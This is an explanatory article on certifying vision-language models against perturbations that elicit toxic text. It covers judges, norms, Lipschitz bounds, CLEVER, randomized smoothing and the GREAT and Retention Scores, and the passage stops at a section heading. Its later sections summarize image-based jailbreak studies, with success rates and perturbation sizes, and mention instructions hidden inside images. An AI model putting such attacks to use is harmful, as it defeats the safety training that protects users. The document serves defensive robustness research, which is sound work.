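# Certified conditional robustness of vision-language models: bounding how often toxic outputs survive image and text perturbations

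## What a toxicity certificate for a vision-language model claims

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Developers train most VLMs to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language, but a small change to the image or prompt can make that training fail. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model produce content it would otherwise refuse. Researchers usually gauge the danger by running attacks and counting how many succeed. A certificate is a proved statement that no change below a stated size, including changes nobody has tried, turns a non-toxic verdict into a toxic one or lowers some probability below a stated value.

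A proof of that kind needs exact definitions of the system, the change and the word "toxic", and much of the certificate's value depends on those definitions.

### From a picture and a prompt to a verdict

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides a typical vision-language model into a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), the projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the reply. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how this works in Google's Gemma 3. The encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, then averages neighbouring patches until 256 "visual tokens" remain. As the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026)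 explains, visual tokens and text tokens (words or pieces of words) form one stream, and the model predicts further text tokens one at a time.

A perturbation can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can change text only in discrete steps, such as replacing a word. Most VLMs also pick each token partly at random, so the same image and prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

Answers in free text have no labels, so a second program, the judge, has to label them. One widely used judge is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic language as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Other researchers use a language model with written grading rules. *Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho,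 2024), one of the first attempts at a robustness certificate for VLMs, used Perspective API for changes to images and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for changes to prompts. The Llama model rated from 1 to 5 how far an answer complied with a harmful instruction. Rudeness and compliance are different, so "toxic" has two meanings in that paper.

Their notation is useful all the same. Write $V(I,T)$ for the text that the VLM produces from image $I$ and prompt $T$. The judge $J$ turns that text into two scores that add up to 1, one for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic". Chaining the two gives

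$$M(I,T) = J(V(I,T)),$$

with components $M_{t}$ (toxic) and $M_{nt}$ (non-toxic). An answer counts as non-toxic if $M_{nt}$ is at least 0.5, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still cuts its toxicity scores at 0.5. The margin is $M_{nt} - M_{t}$, which equals $2M_{nt} - 1$: a non-toxic score of 0.9 means a margin of 0.8, and a score of 0.5 means a margin of zero.

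This makes $M$ a classifier with two classes. Methods for proving things about classifiers are far more developed than those for free text, so the construction lets us use a large body of existing theory. However, every resulting theorem concerns the VLM and the judge together.

### The size of a change

A perturbation is a change to the image or the prompt, and a norm is a rule for measuring the size of that change. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number.

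A grey image has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in the L-infinity norm and $\sqrt{4 \times 0.1^2} = 0.2$ in the L2 norm. Brightening only one pixel by 0.2 is a change of size 0.2 in both norms. So the two changes are equally large in L2, but the second is twice as large in L-infinity.

The gap between the L-infinity and L2 sizes of a change grows with the number of values in the image, because changing each of $d$ numbers by $\varepsilon$ produces an L2 size of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A colour image at Gemma's resolution holds about 2.4 million numbers. Shifting each by one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, which no viewer would notice, gives an L-infinity size of 0.004 but an L2 size of about 6. By comparison, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen,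 Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an L2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Attackers of VLMs often state their limits in L-infinity and certificates often use L2, so the raw numbers must be converted before they can be compared.

For text, the natural measure is a count of edits, such as the number of words replaced. Mathematicians write this as L0.

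### The smallest change that flips the verdict

For an image, the minimum perturbation is the size of the smallest change that brings the non-toxic score down to the threshold:

$$\Delta^I_{\min}(I,T) = \min\{\|\Delta\|_p : M_{nt}(I+\Delta,\,T) \le 0.5\}.$$

The subscript $p$ stands for the chosen norm. Prompts need a detour, since nobody can add 0.1 to a sentence. Li and colleagues use an encoder $s$, which maps a prompt to a vector, and a decoder $\psi$, which maps a vector back to a sentence. The perturbation happens in between:

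$$\Delta^T_{\min}(I,T) = \min\{\|\Delta\|_p : M_{nt}(I,\,\psi(s(T)+\Delta)) \le 0.5\}.$$

The size of the perturbation is now a distance in the encoder's space, which doesn't correspond to a fixed number of changed words. Swapping one word may move the vector much further than a complete rewrite that keeps the meaning. According to the paper's stated limitations, an L0 certificate would be more useful against attacks that work on individual words.

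Researchers can rarely compute the minimum perturbation of a large model exactly, so they bound it from above and below. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the logic for image classifiers. Suppose the true minimum for some image is 2.0. An attacker who gets a toxic answer with a change of size 3.0 has shown that the minimum is at most 3.0, and another who needs only 2.4 lowers that upper bound to 2.4. A certificate gives a lower bound. If its certified radius is 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 succeeds, so the minimum is at least 0.5. Researchers would then know only that the minimum lies between 0.5 and 2.4.

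A failed attack does not raise the lower bound. Cohen and colleagues note that many defences looked robust until someone wrote a stronger attack. They also note that most practical certification methods are conservative, so they may fail to certify a safe input. The true minimum perturbation could therefore be almost any size when an attack never succeeds or when the certified radius is zero.

### Four numbers that look like probabilities

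In an invented example, a VLM captions a photograph of a crowded bus, and the judge gives the caption a non-toxic score of 0.9. A tester submits the same photograph and prompt 100 times, and the judge marks 3 of the 100 captions as toxic. The tester then makes 1,000 copies of the photograph, each with fresh random noise, and collects one caption per copy. The judge marks 80 of these captions as toxic. A standard binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the true share of toxic captions, across all possible noisy copies, is below 10%.

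| Number | What it describes | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The judge's score for one answer | Nothing |
| 3% | Share of toxic answers to one unchanged input | The model's random choice of words |
| 8% | Share of noisy inputs that give a toxic answer | The noise and the choice of words |
| 95% | Confidence in the estimate | Which 1,000 copies the tester happened to draw |

A judge's score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten readers would find the text acceptable, and it does not predict how often the VLM will misbehave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reject the first reading for Perspective. Perspective's scores do not track the severity of a text or the agreement of human annotators, because Jigsaw normalised them against an artificial mix of half toxic and half non-toxic text.

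The share of sampled answers that are toxic depends on the VLM's own randomness, which can have a substantial effect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful text-only requests to four language models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels (refused, partly answered, complied) across runs. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between runs. Larsen attributes this to rounding in the hardware and noise in the judge.

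That is a problem for the definition of $M$, which treats $M_{nt}(I,T)$ as one fixed number. On an unlucky run, the bus photograph has a minimum perturbation of zero. A careful definition either fixes how the model picks its words or averages the score over many answers, but an average can hide a few toxic answers. If 97 captions score 0.95 and three score 0.05, the average is about 0.92, which looks clearly non-toxic.

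Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority verdict based on the share of copies that produce it. Their theorem allows the underlying model to be random, so this share also reflects the VLM's own variability. In the bus example, 92% of noisy copies yield a harmless caption, so the majority verdict of "non-toxic" may well be certified even though the other 8% yield toxic text. Other methods, including the Retention Score, replace the noise with a generator, a model that turns random numbers into new images or paraphrases resembling the original. These methods average the margins instead of counting verdicts.

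A certificate's confidence level describes only how reliable the estimated bound is. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, write it as $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces a false bound. A tester can make it as high as they like by drawing more samples or accepting a looser bound, so a certificate can have 99.9% confidence and still allow almost 40% of answers to be toxic.

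### What "conditional" means

The Retention Score offers *conditional* robustness, meaning robustness given this image and these prompts. The contrast is with a global figure. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, define the global robustness of an image classifier as the average of the minimum perturbation over the whole distribution of data:

$$\Omega(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\Delta_{\min}(x)].$$

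The average minimum perturbation helps in ranking models, but it doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular image. If one image has a minimum perturbation of 0.1 and another has 3.9, the average is 2.0, yet a perturbation of size 0.2 can still make the model fail on the first.

Fixing the image and the prompts only partly solves that problem. "Robust for these twenty prompts" can mean that the bound holds for each prompt or that it holds on average across all twenty. The average can look good even if the model is weak on one prompt, just as the global figure can look good even if the model is weak on one image. Under either reading, the guarantee doesn't cover prompts outside the list, and attackers can write their own.

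### Three questions for any certificate

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users may take the word "guaranteed" to mean more than the mathematics proves.

A smoothing certificate covers a vote over many noisy runs, which is a different system from the VLM that a customer talks to. Seferis and colleagues state that in their version for content moderation, the smoothed system returns only "harmful" or "harmless" and no answer. If a company certifies the vote but deploys the plain model, the certificate does not apply to the deployed model.

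A certificate that gives an L2 radius around one photograph does not cover a reworded prompt or a different photograph. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) describe an attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that hides written instructions inside an image, and the certificate covers this attack only if the hidden text fits within the radius. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends norm-based certificates as a minimal requirement for safe use where security is critical. This modest claim seems right, since a model that fails the requirement is unsafe, but a model that meets it may still be unsafe.

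A certificate applies only to the toxicity judge it was computed with. If the judge changes, $M$ changes and the old certificate no longer applies. Jigsaw retrained Perspective, its toxicity classifier, without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, in which a later version labelled a net 49% fewer prompts toxic. They also report that the service processed only the first 501 characters of any text, so abuse later in a long answer did not affect the score. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until December 31, 2026, after which nobody can recompute scores that depend on it.

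Language-model judges also make mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful after text-only attacks, and they agreed with the judge on 1,437 of them, about 22%. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these answers, did little better than chance. Because the labellers saw only flagged answers, the study measures the first judge's false alarms but not its misses. False alarms inflate the measured success rate of attacks. Misses are worse for a certificate, because the judge then labels a toxic answer "non-toxic" while the proof remains formally correct.

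## 2017 to 2019: From Lipschitz constants to randomized smoothing

A lower bound on the minimum perturbation requires only the margin of the judge's verdict and a limit on how fast that margin can change. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the judge gives a caption a non-toxic score of 0.9 and a toxic score of 0.1, a margin of 0.8, and suppose the margin never changes by more than 4 per unit of L2 distance. An attacker must then move the image by at least 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 to bring the margin down to zero.

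### Margin divided by Lipschitz constant

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned this reasoning into the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. Their theorem covers any number of classes, but two are enough here. Write $m(I)$ for the margin at image $I$, and move in a straight line from $I$ to the perturbed image $I+\Delta$. The total change in the margin is the sum of its slopes along the way:

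$$m(I+\Delta) = m(I) + \int_0^1 \nabla m(I+t\Delta)\cdot\Delta \; dt.$$

The gradient $\nabla m$ lists the slope of the margin with respect to each pixel value. By Hölder's inequality, the product inside the integral is never larger than the length of the gradient times the length of $\Delta$. If $L$ is the greatest gradient length anywhere along the line, then

$$m(I+\Delta) \ge m(I) - L\,\|\Delta\|.$$

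The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\Delta\| < m(I)/L$, so the certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant.

The perturbation and the gradient may be measured in different norms. If the perturbation is measured in L2, so is the gradient, but if the perturbation is measured in L-infinity, the gradient is measured in L1, the sum of its absolute slopes, because the attacker may change every pixel at once.

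The constant $L$ has to hold only for images the attacker can reach. Hein and Andriushchenko draw a ball of radius $R$ around the image, use the largest gradient inside it as $L$, and certify the smaller of $m(I)/L$ and $R$. This local constant is better than a global one because a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them. A global constant is determined by the sharp changes, even when the image is far from them. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

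However, they could compute the bound only for kernel methods (an older family of classifiers) and for networks with one hidden layer. With more layers, the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation grows quickly. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for common networks, which rules out a fast general method unless P equals NP.

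The easy alternative is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. The resulting bound is always valid but usually far too pessimistic. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the bound for the whole network is about a million, and a margin of 0.8 yields a radius of less than one millionth. The network may be much less sensitive than this, because the worst case for one layer rarely coincides with the worst case for the next.

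### CLEVER and the trouble with estimates

Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the local Lipschitz constant from samples. To compute their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), they pick 1,024 random points in a ball around the image, compute the length of the gradient at each, and keep the largest. They repeat this 500 times. The largest value they find is probably still below the true maximum, so they extrapolate to estimate that maximum.

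The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent samples follows one of three families of distributions, of which the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues fitted a reverse Weibull curve to the 500 maxima, took its upper end as the Lipschitz constant, and divided the margin by that constant. For nearly all images, a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit.

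CLEVER was the first score of this kind to work on large image classifiers, including three trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For the classifier ResNet-50 and a randomly chosen wrong class, the score averaged 0.299 in L2, and the perturbations found by a strong attack averaged 0.647. The score should be the smaller of the two, because it is meant as a lower bound on the perturbation needed, and the attack gives an upper bound.

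But CLEVER scores sometimes exceeded the size of a successful attack, which a valid lower bound can never do. On another ImageNet classifier, Inception-v3, the score was larger than the successful L2 perturbation for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small. But on a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the average score was more than twice the size of the average attack (0.599 versus 0.262) when the target was the runner-up class. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem still holds in these cases; the scores were too high because the estimated Lipschitz constant was too low.

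Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, generalized the objection, arguing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to an ordinary, fragile network. The rounding hardly changes the image, so the network is about as fragile as before. But the combined function is now flat except at the jumps between levels. Random points almost surely land on the flat parts, where the gradient is zero, so CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score.

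CLEVER was arguably never meant for a staircase function, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then has a finite constant, but the ramps can be so narrow that the samples almost never hit one. He also pointed out that computers round every number, which can make a gradient vanish without any warning to the user. Such effects are called gradient masking, in which the gradient stops carrying useful information while the model remains vulnerable.

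*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who can see inside their own network. Such a designer knows about the rounding step and can skip it when computing gradients, on the grounds that the rounded image is almost equal to the original. CLEVER also uses the network's raw scores (logits), taken before the final squashing step that tends to flatten gradients.

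They tested this on a 121-layer network and 100 ImageNet images. Masking no longer inflated the score: the average against the runner-up class was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with masking by coarser colours and 0.115 with masking by JPEG compression.

The reply deals with masking that the designer knows about. CLEVER is still useful for comparing networks, but its estimate is not a certified bound, because the samples can miss a narrow ramp, and the curve fitted to them then doesn't account for it.

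A VLM's output also changes in steps. If the model always picks its most likely token, a slight change to the image usually leaves the answer unchanged, but at some point one token flips and the judge's score jumps. The non-toxic score $M_{nt}$ then has zero gradient almost everywhere and no finite Lipschitz constant. The designer's trick fails here too, because a written sentence is not almost equal to the probabilities it came from.

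### How noise supplies the constant

Averaging over random noise removes the jumps. Take any function $h$ with values between 0 and 1, such as the non-toxic score, and replace its value at $x$ by its average over many noisy copies of $x$:

$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[h(x+\varepsilon)], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 \mathrm{Id}).$$

Each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. $H$ is smooth even if $h$ is not, and its Lipschitz constant depends only on $\sigma$.

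To see why, write the average as an integral over all possible noisy images $t$, each weighted by a bell curve centred at $x$. If $x$ moves, the values $h(t)$ stay where they are and only the weights change. We can therefore differentiate the bell curve and leave $h$ alone, which gives Stein's lemma:

$$\nabla H(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\varepsilon\, h(x+\varepsilon)].$$

The slope of $H$ in any direction $u$ of length 1 is the same expression with $u\cdot\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the slope is at most

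$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|u\cdot\varepsilon| = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx \frac{0.798}{\sigma}.$$

The first equality holds because $u\cdot\varepsilon$ is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, so its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives this proof for $\sigma = 1$, and Li and colleagues later used the same constant for scores computed with a generator.

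The bound is twice as large as necessary. Because $h$ is never negative, noise against the direction of $u$ can only lower the slope, but the bound counts it as raising the slope. The steepest case is a function equal to 1 wherever $u\cdot\varepsilon$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. After smoothing, its slope is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.399/\sigma$, and no function with values in [0,1] gives a steeper one. Delattre and colleagues state this smaller constant under the assumption that the original function has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the argument here doesn't need that assumption.

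The margin can change up to twice as fast as the score, so its tight Lipschitz constant is $2 \times 0.399/\sigma = 0.798/\sigma$. This equals $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, which is exact for a margin in [−1,1] but loose by a factor of two for a score in [0,1].

Write $p$ for the smoothed non-toxic score. The basic certificate then becomes

$$r_{\text{linear}} = \frac{2p-1}{\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma} \approx 1.2533\,\sigma\,(2p-1).$$

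For $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, this radius is 0.251. Dividing the distance from the score to the threshold, 0.4, by the loose constant gives half that radius.

The margin can't exceed 1, so the linear radius can't exceed $1.2533\,\sigma$, even if every noisy copy gives a harmless answer. With $\sigma = 0.25$, this limit is 0.313. Salman and colleagues report half this limit because they apply the loose constant to each class separately.

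### Cohen's radius

The linear bound is loose because it assumes the steepest possible slope all the way from $x$ to the threshold. That slope can occur only where $p$ is 0.5. At $p = 0.99$, nearly all noisy copies agree, and a small shift can't change many of them. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the slope there is at most 0.11, compared with 1.6 at the threshold.

Cohen and colleagues found the exact answer by working out which model would be the worst. Suppose we know only that a share $p$ of the noisy copies of an image gets a non-toxic verdict. When the attacker shifts the image by $r$, all its noisy copies move with it. In the worst case, all the images that get a toxic verdict lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, so the copies move straight towards them. The proof resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics about telling two distributions apart.

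For a flat boundary, the calculation involves only one dimension. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be its inverse, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. After a shift of size $r$, the smoothed non-toxic probability is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The majority verdict holds as long as this is above one half, so the certified radius is

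$$r_{\text{Cohen}} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

In the bus example, a tester found with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of noisy copies yield a toxic caption, so $p$ is at least 0.9. If the noise had $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius is 0.320. The table gives further values for the same noise level.

| Non-toxic share $p$ | Linear radius | Cohen's radius | Share guaranteed after a shift of 0.25 |
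|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.228 |
| 0.9 | 0.251 | 0.320 | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 0.307 | 0.582 | 0.908 |
| 0.999 | 0.313 | 0.773 | 0.982 |

Near the threshold the two radii agree, but towards $p = 1$ Cohen's keeps growing while the linear one stalls.

For toxicity, the shifted-probability bound in the last column may matter more than the radius, which guarantees only that the majority verdict stays the same. With $p = 0.99$, the probability of a non-toxic answer is at least 0.908 after a shift of 0.25 and at least 0.628 after a shift of 0.5. An operator who can tolerate 10% toxic answers but not 37% could accept the first shift and reject the second.

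The bound also holds when $p$ is the average of the judge's scores instead of the share of non-toxic verdicts. Salman and colleagues, and Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved that $\Phi^{-1}(H(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any $h$ with values in [0,1]. The average and the share are not interchangeable, though, because up to 2% of the answers can score 0.5 or lower even when the average score is 0.99.

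Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on that class's share, with a 0.1% risk of error. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The number of samples limits the radius even for a perfect model. If all 1,000 of 1,000 copies give harmless answers, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.993 and the radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ is about 0.62. With 100,000 copies, all harmless, the radius rises only to about 0.95.

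More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also obscures the image, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of photographs and certifiably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. At a radius of 3.0, their best result came from $\sigma = 1$, with 44% of photographs classified correctly and 12% certifiably so. Salman and colleagues raised the certified share at a radius of 1.5 from 28.6% to 38.2% by training against attacks on the smoothed classifier. A radius of 1.5 is roughly enough to cover a shift of one brightness step in every pixel value.

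### The guarantee belongs to the smoothed model

Cohen's theorem holds for any original model, including transformers and discontinuous models. The method therefore scales to networks of any size, but for the same reason the theorem implies nothing about the original model's answer to any single image.

A VLM might answer every image harmlessly except one, which lies at an L2 distance of 0.01 from the bus photograph. Random noise would almost never produce exactly that image, so a tester could collect 100,000 harmless captions and certify a radius of 0.95. An attacker who knows the image could still get toxic text from the plain model by changing the photograph by 0.01.

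The certificate is still true, because in the smoothed model the attacker's image produces a harmless majority like any other. (For linear classifiers the distinction disappears: Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing doesn't change their verdicts.)

In practice, the smoothed classifier abstains when its sample of votes is too close to determine a winner. An attacker may be able to force frequent abstentions by finding a change inside the certified radius that brings the vote near 50%. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a lead of some fixed size instead of a bare majority, and the shifted-probability bound provides this guarantee.

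### Why transformers haven't made smoothing obsolete

A usable Lipschitz constant for the original model would make the votes and sampling unnecessary. It would also help smoothing, because Cohen's radius is the best possible only if $p$ is all we know. Delattre and colleagues combined $p$ with a Lipschitz bound for a CIFAR-10 network built to have a constant of at most 5. Using the linear formula throughout, they certified 27.2% of images at a radius of 0.25 from the Lipschitz bound alone, 28.2% from smoothing alone and 39.1% from both together. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends the idea to local constants and suggests that better estimates of these would close more of the gap between theory and practice.

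VLMs, however, consist largely of transformers, whose sensitivity is hard to bound. Their central operation, attention, mixes information between tokens using weights that depend on products of the tokens with each other, so its sensitivity grows with the magnitude of the input. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) credits Kim and colleagues (2021) with proving that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

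*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that a finite Lipschitz constant does exist if the inputs are bounded. Pixel values always are, so the practical obstacle is the size of the constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention and residual connections of a 145-million-parameter language model, removed its normalization layers, and capped its weights throughout training. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the caps until the accuracy matched, the bound rose to $10^{264}$.

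Dividing by a number this large makes any certificate useless. The true sensitivity is probably far lower, since the bound multiplies worst cases across layers, and Newhouse and colleagues observed much smaller internal values than the worst case allows. But a certificate must use the proved bound. Their model was also tiny compared with the 70-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues used only as a judge.

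Other researchers drop standard attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) builds on ShiftViT, an image classifier that shifts features between neighbouring patches instead of computing attention, and reports the best certified robustness so far for a transformer-based architecture. Even so, the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) found no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. According to the survey, Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

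Even a good Lipschitz bound on the transformer would not be enough for a VLM, because the model then chooses discrete words, and a small change in the transformer's output can abruptly change which word it chooses. Randomized smoothing needs only the classification results on noisy inputs, so researchers used it to certify VLMs in 2025.

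## 2023 to 2024: Robustness scores computed from generated images and prompts

In June 2023 two groups of researchers showed that an altered image can easily undo a VLM's safety training. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tested three open models on 1,225 text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and used Perspective to rate every answer for six kinds of abuse. The share of MiniGPT-4's answers that scored above 0.5 on at least one of the six rose from 34.8% with an ordinary image to as much as 67.2% with an altered one. It rose from 34.2% to 61.3% for InstructBLIP, and from 9.2% to 52.3% for LLaVA, whose language model had the most thorough safety training of the three.

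A single image worked across all of these prompts. The researchers also reviewed MiniGPT-4's answers to 40 openly harmful requests by hand. The model complied with 26.2% of requests for attacks on particular groups of people when given the unaltered image, and 78.5% when given the most effective altered image. Images built against one model also made the other two more toxic, but the effect was weaker.

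Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, altered images and obtained toxic text in every test on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. The average L2 size of the change to the image ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. They counted an answer as toxic if it contained a chosen offensive word, which is a cruder test than Perspective. Each attack gave an upper bound on the minimum perturbation needed to produce toxic text, but nobody had a lower bound for these models.

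Text attacks of the time succeeded in at most 8% of attempts against Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training. Carlini and colleagues also ran these attacks on an older model, using test problems they had already solved by brute force. The better attack solved only about 11% of them, so the failures against Vicuna were poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

Qi and colleagues doubted that existing robustness certificates would help. Certification took too much computation for models of this size, and most methods needed a fixed set of classes, whereas a VLM writes free text. The methods also assumed small perturbations, but someone trying to jailbreak a model doesn't need to make the image look innocent. The Retention Score, which appeared a year and a half later, addresses the first two objections. It uses only ordinary queries and has a judge sort the answers into two classes, but the third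 objection still applies to it.

### The GREAT Score

The Retention Score adapts the GREAT Score, a method for image classifiers that Li and colleagues posted in 2023 and published at NeurIPS in 2024. They wanted a measure of robustness that did not depend on the choice of test images. When they ranked ImageNet classifiers by attacking them on a random 10,000 of the 50,000 test images, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from the full set, where 1 would mean an identical order.

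They replaced the test set with a generator, which can supply as many images as the tester wants. They used two kinds. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. A diffusion model is trained to turn pure noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. In both cases, the generator $G$ takes a list $z$ of independent Gaussian random numbers, each with standard deviation 1, and returns an image $G(z)$.

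The tester passes each generated image to the classifier and compares the probability of the correct class, $f_c$, with the highest probability of any other class. The difference is the margin. If the classifier gets the image wrong, the margin is negative and the method "clips" it to zero. Multiplying by a constant gives the local score:

$$g(G(z)) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\max\Big\{f_c(G(z)) - \max_{k\neq c} f_k(G(z)),\; 0\Big\}.$$

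The GREAT Score is the average of this quantity over all the images that the generator can produce:

$$\widehat{\Omega}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\mathrm{Id})}\,[\,g(G(z))\,].$$

The constant, about 1.2533, also appears in the linear radius of randomized smoothing with $\sigma = 1$. Here the generator's random numbers replace the pixel noise, but the proof does not fully justify this substitution.

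Li and colleagues interpret the result as a mean certified L2 radius. Their first theorem states that $\widehat{\Omega}(f)$ is a lower bound on the true global robustness $\Omega(f)$, the average minimum perturbation, "with respect to" the generator. The qualification matters because the generator's images may be easier than real ones. Li and colleagues scored 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers on 500 generated images and on 500 real test images. The real images gave a lower score for 15 classifiers and the same score for the other two.

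In practice the tester averages over a finite number of images, $n$. A second theorem gives the number needed for the sample average to fall within $\epsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{32e\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 32,000 images, while Li and colleagues used 500. But that requirement is much larger than necessary. Every local score lies between 0 and 1.2533, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives the same precision with only 290 images. With 500 images, the error is below 0.08 with 95% confidence, so sampling error is a minor concern here.

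For all 17 classifiers, the GREAT Score was below the average size of the perturbations found by a strong attack. For one of the best classifiers, the score was 0.507 and the average was 1.859. A valid lower bound should be below the attack's average, but an invalid one could be too if the attack used larger perturbations than necessary.

The score's ranking of classifiers had a correlation of 0.66 with a public leaderboard based on attacks. Li and colleagues raised this to 0.90 by calibrating the score, which meant rescaling the classifiers' output probabilities so that the ranking agreed as closely as possible with the results of an attack. The calibrated score therefore isn't independent of attacks. Calibration also raised the score of the classifier above from 0.507 to 1.216, although rescaling doesn't change which class comes first for any image and so can't change the minimum perturbation.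 The uncalibrated score depends just as much on how confident a classifier's probabilities are.

Li and colleagues then applied the score to six commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They generated 500 faces for each of four groups: old, young, with eyeglasses and without. All six services scored lower on faces with eyeglasses. Their later work on VLMs also uses generated faces, compares groups and tests remote services.

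### Retention-I: varying the image

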